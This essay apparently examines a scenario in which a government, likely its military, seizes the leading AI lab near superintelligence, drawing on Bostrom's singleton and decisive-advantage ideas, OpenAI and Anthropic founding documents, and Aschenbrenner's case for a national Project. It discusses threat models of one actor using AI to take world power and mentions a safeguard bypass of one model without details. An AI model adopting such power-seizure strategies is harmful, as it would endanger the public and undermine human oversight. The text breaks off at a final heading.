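# Government takeover of a leading AI project and the loss of developer control

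## The scenario and the terms it uses

A government takeover of a leading AI project is a scenario in AI governance in which a national government, most likely through its military, takes control of the company closest to superintelligence, and the people who built the system no longer decide what it is for. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in nearly every field of thought. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026), the idea used to circulate mainly among AI safety researchers, in classified policy discussions and in speculative scenario writing. A dispute in early 2026 between the US Department of War and the AI company Anthropic over military use of AI brought it to a wider public. By November, the argument for seizure was being made publicly in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026), which urged the American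 left to aim at expropriating the AI companies.

### How a takeover would unfold

Private companies do most advanced AI development today, and they do it "with minimal oversight", in the words of *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a study of what would follow if the US government brought the work under its direct control. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas.)

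The scenario begins when a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind), builds a system that can do much of its researchers' work. The system helps design a successor that works even faster, and the lab pulls ahead of its rivals. Officials had thought of AI as a commercial technology with some military uses. Now they see a system in a private data centre that could invent weapons, break into an enemy's networks and plan campaigns better than any general staff. They fear that a rival state will steal it or build its own within months. So the state seizes the computers and the trained model, and puts the staff to work under security clearances and government orders. In this full takeover, the government decides what the system works on, whether officials keep the founders as technical managers or dismiss them.

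Some people in the industry say that the first step is close. In November 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. This is one executive's judgment, apparently prompted by a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with an AI system's help, that was still unverified. The scenario depends less on whether Wang is right than on whether officials come to agree with him and what they then want to do. Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari responded by calling for a pause on advanced development and a ban on superintelligence, which is quite different from what a state that wanted to own the technology would do.

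In the milder variant, military oversight, the company keeps its owners, managers and paying customers, but military or security officials supervise it and can overrule it. Some decisions need their consent, such as who may use the strongest model or when a large training run may start.

In *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* (2025), Seth Herd imagines how a takeover might begin. A couple of men turn up at each leading lab, apologise for the bother, and say that their bosses would like to follow the company's progress and that everyone hopes it never has to become official. Congress holds no vote and nobody issues an order. The visitors watch, and when AGI looks imminent, the government takes partial or complete control. Herd considers outright nationalization too clumsy to be realistic at short notice, so in his scenario oversight comes first and may or may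 not lead to greater control. He also says he is no expert in government or law. The scene is not evidence that officials would behave this way, but it illustrates how hard it could be for a founder to say exactly when control passed.

### Singleton and decisive strategic advantage

Much of the vocabulary for this scenario comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and to control the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory.

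Under this definition, the agency could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. It could even be a moral code, if everyone followed it and it enforced itself. A singleton need not run people's lives in detail, since it could contain many different independent agents with their own aims, as a liberal state does. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races. Bostrom says that they could be good, bad or neutral, and he thinks it more likely than not that one will eventually form.

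Military writers use "singleton" in a slightly different sense. Zweibelson (2023), in the Marine Corps University Press article *The Singleton Paradox*, uses it mainly for an AI that takes over central decision-making for whole organisations or societies, on behalf of whichever nation or group builds it first. In Bostrom's sense, a government that merely owned such an AI could itself be the singleton, with humans still giving the orders.

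In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages that would let a project dominate the world completely. A project with this advantage could form a singleton, but it might decline to use it. Bostrom's example is the United States between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons and may have been in a position to impose its will.

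Members of Katja Grace's online reading group on the book debated that example in *Superintelligence 7* (2014). One pointed out that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so a few atom bombs might not have defeated it. Grace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world this way, a small group inside the bomb project would have found it very hard to do so. Her point is central to the developers' position, because the people who build a decisive technology may not be the people who can use it.

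Bostrom's book uses a simple calculation to show how a company's lead could become decisive. Two projects' systems reach the human baseline six months apart. Each then needs nine months to reach the "crossover", the point beyond which the system contributes more to its own improvement than all outside work does, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. The leader gets there in month twelve, but the follower reaches the baseline in month six and the crossover only in month fifteen. The leader therefore has strong superintelligence for three months before the follower enters the explosive phase, which gives the leader time to disable its competitors.

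Across six strategic technologies of the twentieth century, Bostrom counts gaps of between one month and five years from the leader to the next country, so a six-month lead is not unusual. The nine months and the three months, however, are assumptions, and changing them changes the answer. *AGI and World Government*, a more recent paper from the research organisation Forethought, says that the leader's power depends on how fast the growth is, how long it lasts and how little it relies on parties outside the project. Nobody knows these values yet, and Forethought concludes only that a very fast, sustained and concentrated explosion cannot be ruled out.

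The same reading group produced an argument that a company with such a lead would probably lose it to a state. The group first estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a 10,000-fold productivity gain to outcompete the rest of the world. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that after a 1,000-fold gain the team would still be smaller than the world's militaries. A team with a budget of a hundred billion dollars would reach the same size after a tenfold gain. He thought it much more likely that others would confiscate a dominant firm's assets by force than that the firm would start taking the world's resources without serious repercussions. His argument assumes that growth is slow enough for armed forces to intervene in time, and he granted that a sudden, unexpected jump in capability could change the result.

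### Bostrom's prediction of 2014

Bostrom writes in *Superintelligence* that governments would likely seek to nationalize any project on their territory that they thought was close to a takeoff, his word for the rapid climb from human-level to far superhuman ability. A powerful state might also try to acquire projects abroad through espionage, theft, bribery, threats or conquest, and might destroy one that it could not acquire.

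The prediction depends on governments seeing superintelligence coming. *Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI* (Carrigan, 2023) quotes at length a passage in which Bostrom sets out the order of events. Prestigious scientists come to believe that superintelligence may be near. The major intelligence agencies then start to monitor the people and groups working on it, and any project that shows enough progress "could then be promptly nationalized". If the aim is only to keep track of the leader, watching the few best-resourced projects may be enough. Agencies might still fail at this because some breakthroughs are hard to forecast, bureaucracies are rigid, and the subject might become taboo for officials or gain a reputation for hype.

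Bostrom's worry that AI research is hard to monitor because it needs only a personal computer is now out of date, since frontier models are trained in enormous data centres that no intelligence service could overlook. Carrigan, a sociologist, also finds it politically naive to assume that technology firms are not already closely tied to the national security state. If he is right, the agencies have less to discover than Bostrom supposed. They also have less reason to seize a project, because they already have part of the relationship they would want.

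Others have since made the forecast with more confidence, above all the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that "In a few years, The Project will be on." Bostrom has meanwhile proposed the Open Global Investment model, a temporary arrangement for the years before superintelligence, which rests on the assumption that states will leave the AI companies in private hands. *Open Global Investment comparisons and criticisms* (2025) discusses that assumption under the objection that the plan will not work.

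### Why the military is the usual candidate

A takeover could in principle be civilian. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) base their argument on the public interest and the companies' finances, without assuming a war. Ackerman wants expropriation partly because the companies are embedding themselves in the security state. Most versions of the scenario still put soldiers or defence officials in charge, for practical reasons.

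Defence receives roughly half of what the US Congress appropriates each year, so it could absorb a frontier lab's costs more easily than any civilian science agency could. The defence establishment also already has clearances, classified networks, guarded sites and rules for punishing people who leak secrets, all of which a civilian ministry would have to borrow.

The most important reason is probably the sense of threat. Herd expects national security staff to grasp what AGI means before elected politicians do, because thinking about the balance of power is their job. He adds that the armed forces have a legitimate claim to jurisdiction, while intelligence agencies are wary of operating inside the United States after past scandals. Officials who first learn of the technology as a foreign threat will tend to give it to the people who handle such threats. *Narrow AI Nanny*, a paper on how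 a state might dominate with AI short of general intelligence, goes further and argues that a decisive advantage is most likely to arise in the reconnaissance arm of a nuclear superpower. In that case there may be no company to take over, because the government would have run the secret programme from the start.

The usual precedent is the Manhattan Project, the American effort that built the atomic bomb. Bostrom uses it to distinguish the size of the group that builds a system from the size of the group that controls whether, how and when it is built. About 130,000 people worked on the bomb at the peak, most of them construction workers and plant operators. The scientists answered to the military, which answered to the government, which answered to the voters.

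### Four things a developer can lose

The Cairo Review remarks that the term "nationalization" can obscure as much as it clarifies. One reason is that control of an AI system has several parts: ownership of the company, custody of the model weights, the decision to release a model, and the choice of the system's goals. A state can take one of these from the developer without taking the others.

Ownership means holding a company's shares, with the profits and any votes that come with them. It does not necessarily bring control. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* (2026) describes proposals for publicly held non-voting shares, which would give citizens part of the AI companies' profits but no say in how the companies are run. It also mentions golden shares, which would let a government veto a company's actions when public safety is at stake. A state could hold a golden share and leave practically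 all of the profit to private owners.

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model or train it further without the company's consent. Unlike a steel mill, weights are a file, so a government could take a copy and leave the company with its own. The company would still lose exclusive control over how people use the model.

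A developer has already temporarily lost control over whether to release its models. A 2026 executive order asked companies to give the US government access to new frontier models for up to 30 days before other partners received them, and said it did not create any mandatory licensing. Days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department put mandatory export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI governance narratives* (2026) describes this as exactly what the order had said the government would not do.

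The directive barred all foreign nationals from accessing the models, whether inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., gave no specifics about the security concern, and forced the company to switch off both models for all customers. Anthropic believed that a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards had prompted the directive, and it thought the vulnerabilities found with that method were minor and already known. This is the company's own account. Anthropic kept its shares and model weights throughout, but the ban also covered its foreign employees, which limited who at the company could work with the models.

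A developer that loses control over a model's release can also lose some of the financial benefit of owning it. In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced, the policy analyst Dean Ball argued that a lab earns back much of a model's training cost in the few months after launch, before competitors catch up, so every week of delay costs it money.

The choice of goals matters most to the developers, and it is the easiest to confuse with another problem, alignment. Alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals that its makers or controllers intend, but it doesn't determine whose goals those are. If a lab solved alignment perfectly and its system did exactly what its legitimate operator asked, the system would do the same for a new operator who took over the hardware. Herd also worries that several groups might each control a well-aligned AGI, and that one of them might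 order its AGI to strike first.

In a full takeover, the developer loses its shares, the model weights, the final say on release, and the choice of goals. Under military oversight, it keeps the shares and probably the weights but loses the final say on release. Whether it also keeps the choice of goals depends on whether the supervisors can only forbid actions or can also order them. An officer who can block a release has a veto over the company's plans. If the officer can also order the company to retrain the model for targeting, the state has in effect set the goals, even though the company still pays to run the model.

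### What makes it a nightmare for the developers

"Nightmare" has its ordinary meaning here; Bostrom's own categories are only good, bad and neutral. The founders of OpenAI, and later of Anthropic, feared what companies like Google and Meta would do with AI and, as Schneier and Sanders recall, claimed that only their own labs could be trusted to develop it in humanity's interest. If one of these labs succeeded technically and a military then used the lab's AI to make its own government supreme, the founders' work, including their work on safety, would have provided the means to create an order that they set out to prevent and could no longer influence.

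Bostrom's account of bad singletons, worlds with one supreme agency, explains why the mistake might never be corrected. When an ordinary state goes wrong, other states may overtake it or intervene, some of its people can leave, ideas and inventions filter in from outside, and more flourishing societies give its reformers a model. A singleton has no other societies outside it to help in these ways. "All the eggs are in one basket", Bostrom writes, and surveillance and other security technologies might also let the agency suppress internal challenges, so that it could last forever. Political writers use the term lock-in for a condition in which those in power can no longer be removed or corrected.

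None of this makes a government's singleton bad by definition. An elected government can claim a mandate that no company's founders have, and some people outside the labs would feel safer if it held the weights. Bostrom's warning about a decisive lead covers elite groups and individuals as well as states, so it would also apply to a lab that kept control of its own AI. Schneier and Sanders think the labs' claim to special trust has already failed, because market incentives led both companies to protect investor value.

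## The hope that careful developers would build a good future

Many of the people who founded the leading labs believed that somebody would build superintelligence whether or not they took part. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, it seemed good for someone other than Google to do it first. The exchange opens *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of messages released through Musk's lawsuit against Altman and on OpenAI's blog.

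The case for this hope is serious. If nobody can stop the technology, a careful person who refuses to build it protects no one, because people who worry less will build it instead. A careful team with a lead can use some of that lead to work on safety, and can then use the system to benefit everyone. The physicist Max Tegmark, a critic of this view, says the AI safety community has split into two camps. The camp that holds this view says superintelligence is inevitable, so their own group or company had better be the one to build it.

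To get from there to a good future, the argument needs four premises:

1. The careful developer gets there first.
2. The system is aligned with the developer's goals.
3. The developer is still in charge when it matters, which is when someone decides what the system will do with its power.
4. The developer uses it well.

If each of the four premises has an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the whole plan has about a 41 per cent chance of success. Supporters have written at length about alignment, a fair amount about good use, and less about whether the developer would still be in charge. When they did discuss who would be in charge, they mostly had rival founders and companies in mind.

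### An AI that works out what people would want

The most ambitious account of how a developer could use superintelligence well, and one of the oldest, is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). It describes what his small nonprofit, the Singularity Institute, would ask a superintelligence to do if the institute managed to build one safely.

Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Fred's volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B, because he would ask for it if he knew the facts. The proposal applies this idea to all of humanity. The AI would estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had become more like the people they wish they were, and had matured together. It would then act only where those wishes agree.

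Yudkowsky uses several rough measures to decide when the AI may act. "Spread" is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wish is, "muddle" is how far it contradicts itself, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now. The strength and clarity of a preference count as well as the number of people who hold it, so a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to steer humanity towards something specific. If people's wishes turned out too chaotic to predict, it would call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

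Yudkowsky's promise was fairly modest, and he made it to everyone then alive, about six billion people, and through them to their descendants. He hoped for emergency help and "a breathing space to grow up", after which people could vote directly on their future. Humanity's extrapolated wishes could replace the first version of the AI with something else entirely.

The proposal requires very little trust in the developers. Yudkowsky calls the programmers "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else. To test this, he imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligence and sincerely want to avoid ruining the future. Telling them to adopt Western values would be useless because they would refuse, but an outsider could ask them to look beyond their present opinions and include everybody. Yudkowsky concludes that he should follow the same advice.

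Yudkowsky writes that for the programmers, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." They may halt the project, or appoint a "Last Judge" who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. If the first design fails, they may try others, up to about three in all. Choosing among three designs gives them log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future. Choosing among sixteen would give them four bits, and Yudkowsky thinks a team trying that many would be looking for a result that suited itself.

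The plan needs the developers to be in charge only until they set the AI irrevocably in motion. After that they have no special role, and a government that seized the project would gain no control over the AI. The danger is a takeover before launch. Yudkowsky writes that until then the programmers can always say no, and humanity will be no worse off. That is true only if no one can overrule them, and a government that took the project before launch could give the system a task of its own.

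Yudkowsky discusses careless researchers, terrorists, and an imaginary man called Dennis who thinks he should own the world, but he never discusses a state seizing the project. This was partly deliberate, because he considered political argument a distraction from the technical problem. He announced that members of his mailing list would have to donate $10 before they could spend 48 hours speculating about what the AI would decide. Putting the technical problem first made sense for a tiny group in 2004, since a project that cannot build an aligned system has nothing worth seizing, but it left the question of control unanswered.

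### Doubts among early supporters

Around 2010, some of Yudkowsky's readers debated online who should be allowed to build a singleton. One argued that a singleton friendly to all humans would be better than extinction, even if somebody else built it. Another asked how an outsider could know that it would be friendly to all humans and not only to its creators.

He asked the others to imagine a group, perhaps a foreign government or a start-up, that says it is building a singleton for the benefit of all mankind but refuses inspection because it fears competitors. Outsiders could bomb the project, conquer it and use its technology to build their own singleton, conquer it and publish everything, defend it, ignore it, or try to finish first. He predicted that most governments and armies would choose to bomb it or take it over for themselves.

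These were only forum comments, but the argument is good and doesn't depend on the government having bad motives. From outside, a careful project that keeps its methods secret looks much like a selfish one, so a well-meaning official could decide to use force based on the available evidence. Openness would help, but the same participant thought that a project open enough to reassure everyone would no longer be a separate group, and then there would be no careful developer left to win the race.

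Other readers had doubts about extrapolation itself. One asked why an AI that needed to know what people would want in a thousand years shouldn't just wait and ask them then, although he conceded that he might be attacking a caricature. If he was right, humanity needs time to reflect more than it needs a prediction of where reflection would lead. Somebody would have to keep the peace during that time, which makes it more important who is in charge.

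### OpenAI and the fear of an "AGI dictatorship"

Altman's first plan for what became OpenAI was a "Manhattan Project for AI". Although the name came from a military programme, he wanted the technology to belong to the world through a nonprofit. In June 2015 he proposed that a foundation own it and use it "for the good of the world". Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz would decide what that meant when it wasn't obvious. Musk replied, "Agree on all". At this stage the plan relied heavily on the judgment of these wealthy men, and government's main role was as a regulator whose rules the project would obey and support.

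OpenAI's stated goal in its 2016 and 2017 filings, which Fortune (2026) reviewed, was to advance digital intelligence for humanity as a whole, free of any need to make money, with the benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". Spreading AI widely was also meant to keep it safe. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, told a magazine's fact checker in 2016 that many agents with similar capabilities could keep any one bad actor in check.

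Another co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, was more guarded. In January 2016 he told colleagues that "open" meant that everyone should benefit from AI after it was built. He argued that the lab should share less of its science as it got closer to building AI, because an unscrupulous person with enough hardware might otherwise use that science to build an unsafe system. Musk replied, "Yup". Under this plan, a small group would control the technology first and share the benefits afterwards, which works only if the group still controls the technology by then.

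OpenAI's founders understood that a leading AI developer might misuse its position, and they worried first about Google's lab DeepMind and its head, Demis Hassabis. Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has said that the founders wanted a "countervailing force" so that Hassabis would not hold so much power. By his account, as reported by Windows Central, founding OpenAI also wrecked an earlier plan to use Google's lead to improve safety. The premise that the careful developer will build advanced AI first has a weakness, because several people may each think they are the careful one, and their distrust of one another can produce the race they all feared.

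By September 2017 two of the founders distrusted Musk as well. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces a message Sutskever sent to Musk and Altman on 20 September, during negotiations over the company's structure. He and Brockman wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship", so it would be foolish to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. Futurism quotes their warning that the proposed terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reports that they also questioned Altman's desire to be chief executive and whether he had "political goals".

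The message addresses who will be in charge when it matters, but it considers only the founders. Musk had also left out governments in 2016, when he told a reporter that OpenAI existed to keep AI's power from being controlled "by any one company or person". A board designed to stop a founder from becoming a dictator is a real safeguard, but it cannot stop a government from taking the computers.

OpenAI turned these aims into commitments in its 2018 Charter. It stated that its primary duty is to humanity and promised to avoid uses of AI that harm people or "unduly concentrate power". In the best-known clause, it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

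This clause makes the first premise easier to satisfy, since any careful developer will do. The other project need not be private, so on a literal reading the clause could oblige OpenAI to help a government programme that shared its values. The Charter also contains a cautious phrase about control, in which OpenAI promises to use "any influence we obtain over AGI's deployment" for the benefit of all. The drafters evidently did not assume that the company would have the final say, but they didn't explain what would happen if it had no say.

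OpenAI later weakened one of the structures meant to keep the mission in control, even though no government forced it to. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, from a campaign against the company's restructuring, argues that the founders chose a nonprofit because they thought a commercial owner of AGI would harm the public. In a later comparison of what survived the restructuring, the campaign lists the promise to stop and assist as still in place, but the nonprofit's governance of AGI after the company develops it as gone. If that is correct, the nonprofit that the founders created to protect humanity's interest would lose its authority once AGI exists, when that authority was supposed to matter most.

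OpenAI's more recent statements give less weight to the developer's own control. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote in April that key decisions about AI need democratic processes and that labs should not make them alone. He contrasted a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence with one in which people hold decentralised power. The Decoder interpreted the principles as probably, in part, an indirect response to critics of OpenAI's Pentagon deal.

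In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that they do not want power concentrated among a few "companies, governments, or individuals". Musk had left out governments ten years earlier. This is the clearest recognition in the OpenAI documents that a government could hold too much power, but it comes without a plan to prevent that. Altman and Pachocki also promise everyone on Earth a share in the new prosperity and a "personal AGI", and they want an international organisation that could slow development when necessary. A president who took over a lab could cite Altman's remark about democratic processes to defend the takeover.

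### Anthropic and the coalition of democracies

Anthropic's version gives governments a much larger role. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the good outcome in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) and the dangers along the way in a second essay, *The Adolescence of Technology: Confronting and Overcoming the Risks of Powerful AI*, published on 26 January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*). In the second essay, Amodei pictures powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" made up of millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person.

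The promise is a century of scientific and economic progress in about ten years, with advances in medicine, mental health, development and peace. Amodei suggested that economies might grow by 10 to 20 per cent a year. After a decade of such growth, they would be 2.6 to 6.2 times their current size.

Amodei intended AI's benefits to reach poor countries as well as rich ones, and he expected some difficulty. North (2025), who annotated extracts from the first essay, reproduces Amodei's points that markets work better in the developed world and that some people may refuse AI's benefits, as some refuse vaccines. North commented that technology was already creating plutocrats quite quickly.

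Amodei relies on a coalition of democracies to make this future safe. He writes that if the United States and its allies became dominant in powerful AI, they could defend themselves against autocracies, contain them and limit their abuses. He therefore wants to deny advanced chips to China's government, and he says Anthropic supplies AI to American and allied defence and intelligence agencies because democracies need to be strengthened. Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calls the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to America's security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences.

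Because the plan involves arming states, Amodei has to say more than Yudkowsky or OpenAI's founders did about what states might do. He imagines one country's military owning the entire "country of geniuses" while no other country has anything comparable. He says the others would be like mice at war with humans, and the result could be a global totalitarian dictatorship. Developers fear nearly the same outcome from a full government takeover.

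He then ranks the actors that worry him. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, non-democratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. Democracies rank so high because AI could remove a safeguard against repression, even in a country with free elections. Repression has always needed many people to carry it out, some of whom refuse, whereas AI needs very few.

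In this ranking, Amodei mentions seizure only for non-democratic countries that host data centres. These countries "could in principle expropriate" the machines and use the AI inside them. He does not make the same point about a democracy and its own leading lab, although Anthropic is far more exposed to the US government than to any foreign host. For democracies, he proposes limits on use. He says they should use AI for defence except in ways that would make them resemble their autocratic adversaries. He rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, and he wants strong safeguards on autonomous weapons, perhaps with oversight from outside the executive branch. These limits could protect citizens even after a takeover if the government respected them, but they would not keep the developer in charge.

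Amodei also says that AI companies could misuse their models and their daily contact with millions of users, and that ordinary corporate governance is unlikely to be adequate for them. Compared with a state, they mainly lack legitimacy and infrastructure. He therefore asks for outside scrutiny rather than expecting the public to trust that developers will use AI well.

### The frontier as a source of influence

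Developers accused of ignoring the state can reply that working at the frontier gives them influence over it. In its Charter, OpenAI says it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to address AGI's effects on society, because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. This reasoning is plausible. Officials have more reason to listen to people who know what the next model can do than to outside critics, and a company that supplies the best system can attach conditions to its use. If the careful labs left the field, governments would still buy AI, but from suppliers who set fewer conditions.

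Anthropic's conduct is the main example. Amodei describes the company as "a policy actor and not a political one" that supports regulation and export controls even when the administration disagrees. Many people warned him that this could lead to unfavourable treatment. He answers that Anthropic's valuation had risen more than sixfold in the year it had been taking such positions.

That figure shows that investors did not mind the company's candour, but it is little evidence of whether officials were persuaded. In the same essay, Amodei complains that many American policymakers seem unworried, that some deny AI poses any risks, and that the government supports extreme anti-regulatory policies. He published it at about the time of the dispute with the Pentagon, which would show how much influence the company's position gave it with the government.

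Better lobbying wouldn't remove another difficulty in the reply. A lab has influence because it has something the state wants and cannot get elsewhere, and the state wants it more as the lab's lead grows. That lead helps the lab as long as officials need its consent, but it becomes their reason to take control once they believe they can do without that consent.

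## The case for putting superintelligence under government command

Part of the case for a government takeover comes from people who worked at AI labs. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems smarter than people. He wrote an internal memo criticising the company's security, and in 2024 OpenAI fired him, allegedly for leaking sensitive information. On 4 June that year he released *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay with a chapter on a coming government effort he calls The Project. Fortune (2025) likened his aim to that of George Kennan, the American diplomat who wrote the "Long Telegram" to alert the US elite to the Soviet threat.

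In the chapter, Aschenbrenner forecasts that the US government will end up in charge of superintelligence whether or not anyone likes it, and he calls this his main claim. He also reluctantly recommends government control, because he thinks every alternative is worse. The recommendation needs its own reasons, since a developer could believe the forecast and still dread the outcome.

### How Aschenbrenner expects it to happen

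Aschenbrenner expects Washington to respond to AI as the country responded to Covid, doing very little until the threat is close and then acting suddenly and crudely. In late February 2020 the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated trillions of dollars, more than 10 per cent of GDP.

In Aschenbrenner's scenario, AI brings the big technology companies more than $100 billion a year by 2025 or 2026 and outperforms people with doctorates at solving problems. By 2027 or 2028, models trained on clusters costing over $100 billion begin to automate software engineering and other office work. Leading scientists, executives and officials gradually come to agree that AGI is near. Then something frightens them, perhaps a model that helps novices make biological weapons or one that hacks critical systems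 by itself. Aschenbrenner thinks the discovery of Chinese spies inside the labs is fairly likely to be a major factor. Around 2026 or 2027, people in the Pentagon and Congress start asking whether the United States needs a Manhattan Project for AGI.

He thinks literal nationalization is possible but predicts "a more suave orchestration", in which the labs deal with the Department of Defense much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. The labs, the large cloud companies and the government might form a joint venture through defence contracts. The labs would agree to merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), just as they made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023. Congress would pay for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He expects the project to be under way by 2027 or 2028 and superintelligence to follow by 2030.

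A lab inside The Project would probably keep some of its profits but lose the choice of goals, just as Boeing does not decide which wars its bombers fight in. On paper this still looks like the milder variant of the scenario, because a defence contractor keeps its shareholders and managers. Boeing built the B-29, B-47 and B-52 bombers with the military and then used the technology in the 707 airliner. Aschenbrenner expects the labs to develop civilian uses of superintelligence in a similar way once "the initial peril has passed". Developers who hoped to build a very good world would have to wait, and the government would presumably decide when the peril was over.

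So far Aschenbrenner's forecast has done better on technology than on politics. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a scorecard on a personal blog, found that by 21 May 2026 most of the technical predictions it examined had come true, had gained support or were on course. But the labs had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, no coalition of democracies had formed, and export controls had loosened. Some of his deadlines run to 2028 or later, so he may still be right. The export controls placed on two Anthropic models in June, after the scorecard's cutoff, are evidence that officials will overrule a lab at short notice, but they did not create a national project.

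Official bodies have endorsed parts of the idea. In its 2024 report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *Bipartisan Report Recommends Manhattan Project Approach to Develop Advanced AI Systems* (Rinko, 2024) described this as a programme to fund and develop AGI to outpace China. SCSP, a Washington research group, likewise urged "moonshot" programmes, with public funding and investment in infrastructure, in its *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump’s Transition Team*. A government could do all of this through grants and contracts while leaving every lab in private hands, so support for a national effort is only weak evidence that officials want to take over the companies.

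### His reasons for wanting it

Aschenbrenner gives four reasons why the government should be in charge: the chain of command, espionage, safety and the international situation.

He thinks no chief executive should have sole command of superintelligence, and compares it to giving Elon Musk the final say over the nuclear arsenal. Constitutions, courts and norms such as generals refusing illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries. The AI labs' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested", he writes, apparently referring to the OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days. The US military could already seize power, but nobody proposes restraining it by giving private companies their own nuclear arsenals.

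One of his footnotes weakens this argument. He says that a chief executive who wanted to overthrow the government would not need the lab's employees to cooperate, because AI would already have replaced most of them. By the same reasoning, a president with such a system might not need the generals. The old checks depend on people who can refuse an order, so they may fail if AI makes those people unnecessary.

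Aschenbrenner's argument about espionage depends less on anyone's character. In mid-2024 he predicted that key AGI breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). If a rival state steals the model weights, the United States loses its lead, and the lab's safety precautions lose their value because the thief need not follow them. Aschenbrenner thinks this reason alone justifies government command. Keeping the weights safe would take extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work in sealed facilities, limits on researchers' freedom to leave, and physical protection for the data centres.

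A study by the research organisation RAND, cited in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, supports part of this. It found that without government assistance, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing weights. But the government could provide that assistance without taking command. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* points out that the government could help to secure several projects, and that a single project might provoke larger and earlier attacks. Aschenbrenner's case is strongest for measures that a company can hardly impose on its staff, such as restricting their freedom to leave.

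On safety, he imagines a commander in the middle of an intelligence explosion, the period when AI systems rapidly improve their successors. The alignment tests look ambiguous, and a three-month delay would give the team more confidence. Then intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. Competing start-ups would struggle to agree on a delay, and he fears regulators would be too slow for a crisis that changed every week. A single project could at least make a decision, though he admits he is not confident a government would make a good one.

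A merger would end the race between American labs but not the race with China, which is what makes waiting dangerous in his example. He also concedes that regulation may be appropriate if AI develops more slowly. His case for government command therefore depends heavily on his timeline, which Kannegieter criticised in *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024) for resting on assumptions that need more scrutiny.

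Aschenbrenner wants the United States to build superintelligence in a close alliance with Britain, Japan, South Korea and the NATO countries, pooling talent and supply chains. Other countries, including non-democracies, would get a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that the alliance would not use superintelligence against them offensively. In return, they would give up their own projects and accept limits on dangerous uses. Only a government could make such an offer, but other states would have to trust a promise they could not enforce once the alliance had built superintelligence first.

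### What the Gladstone investigators found

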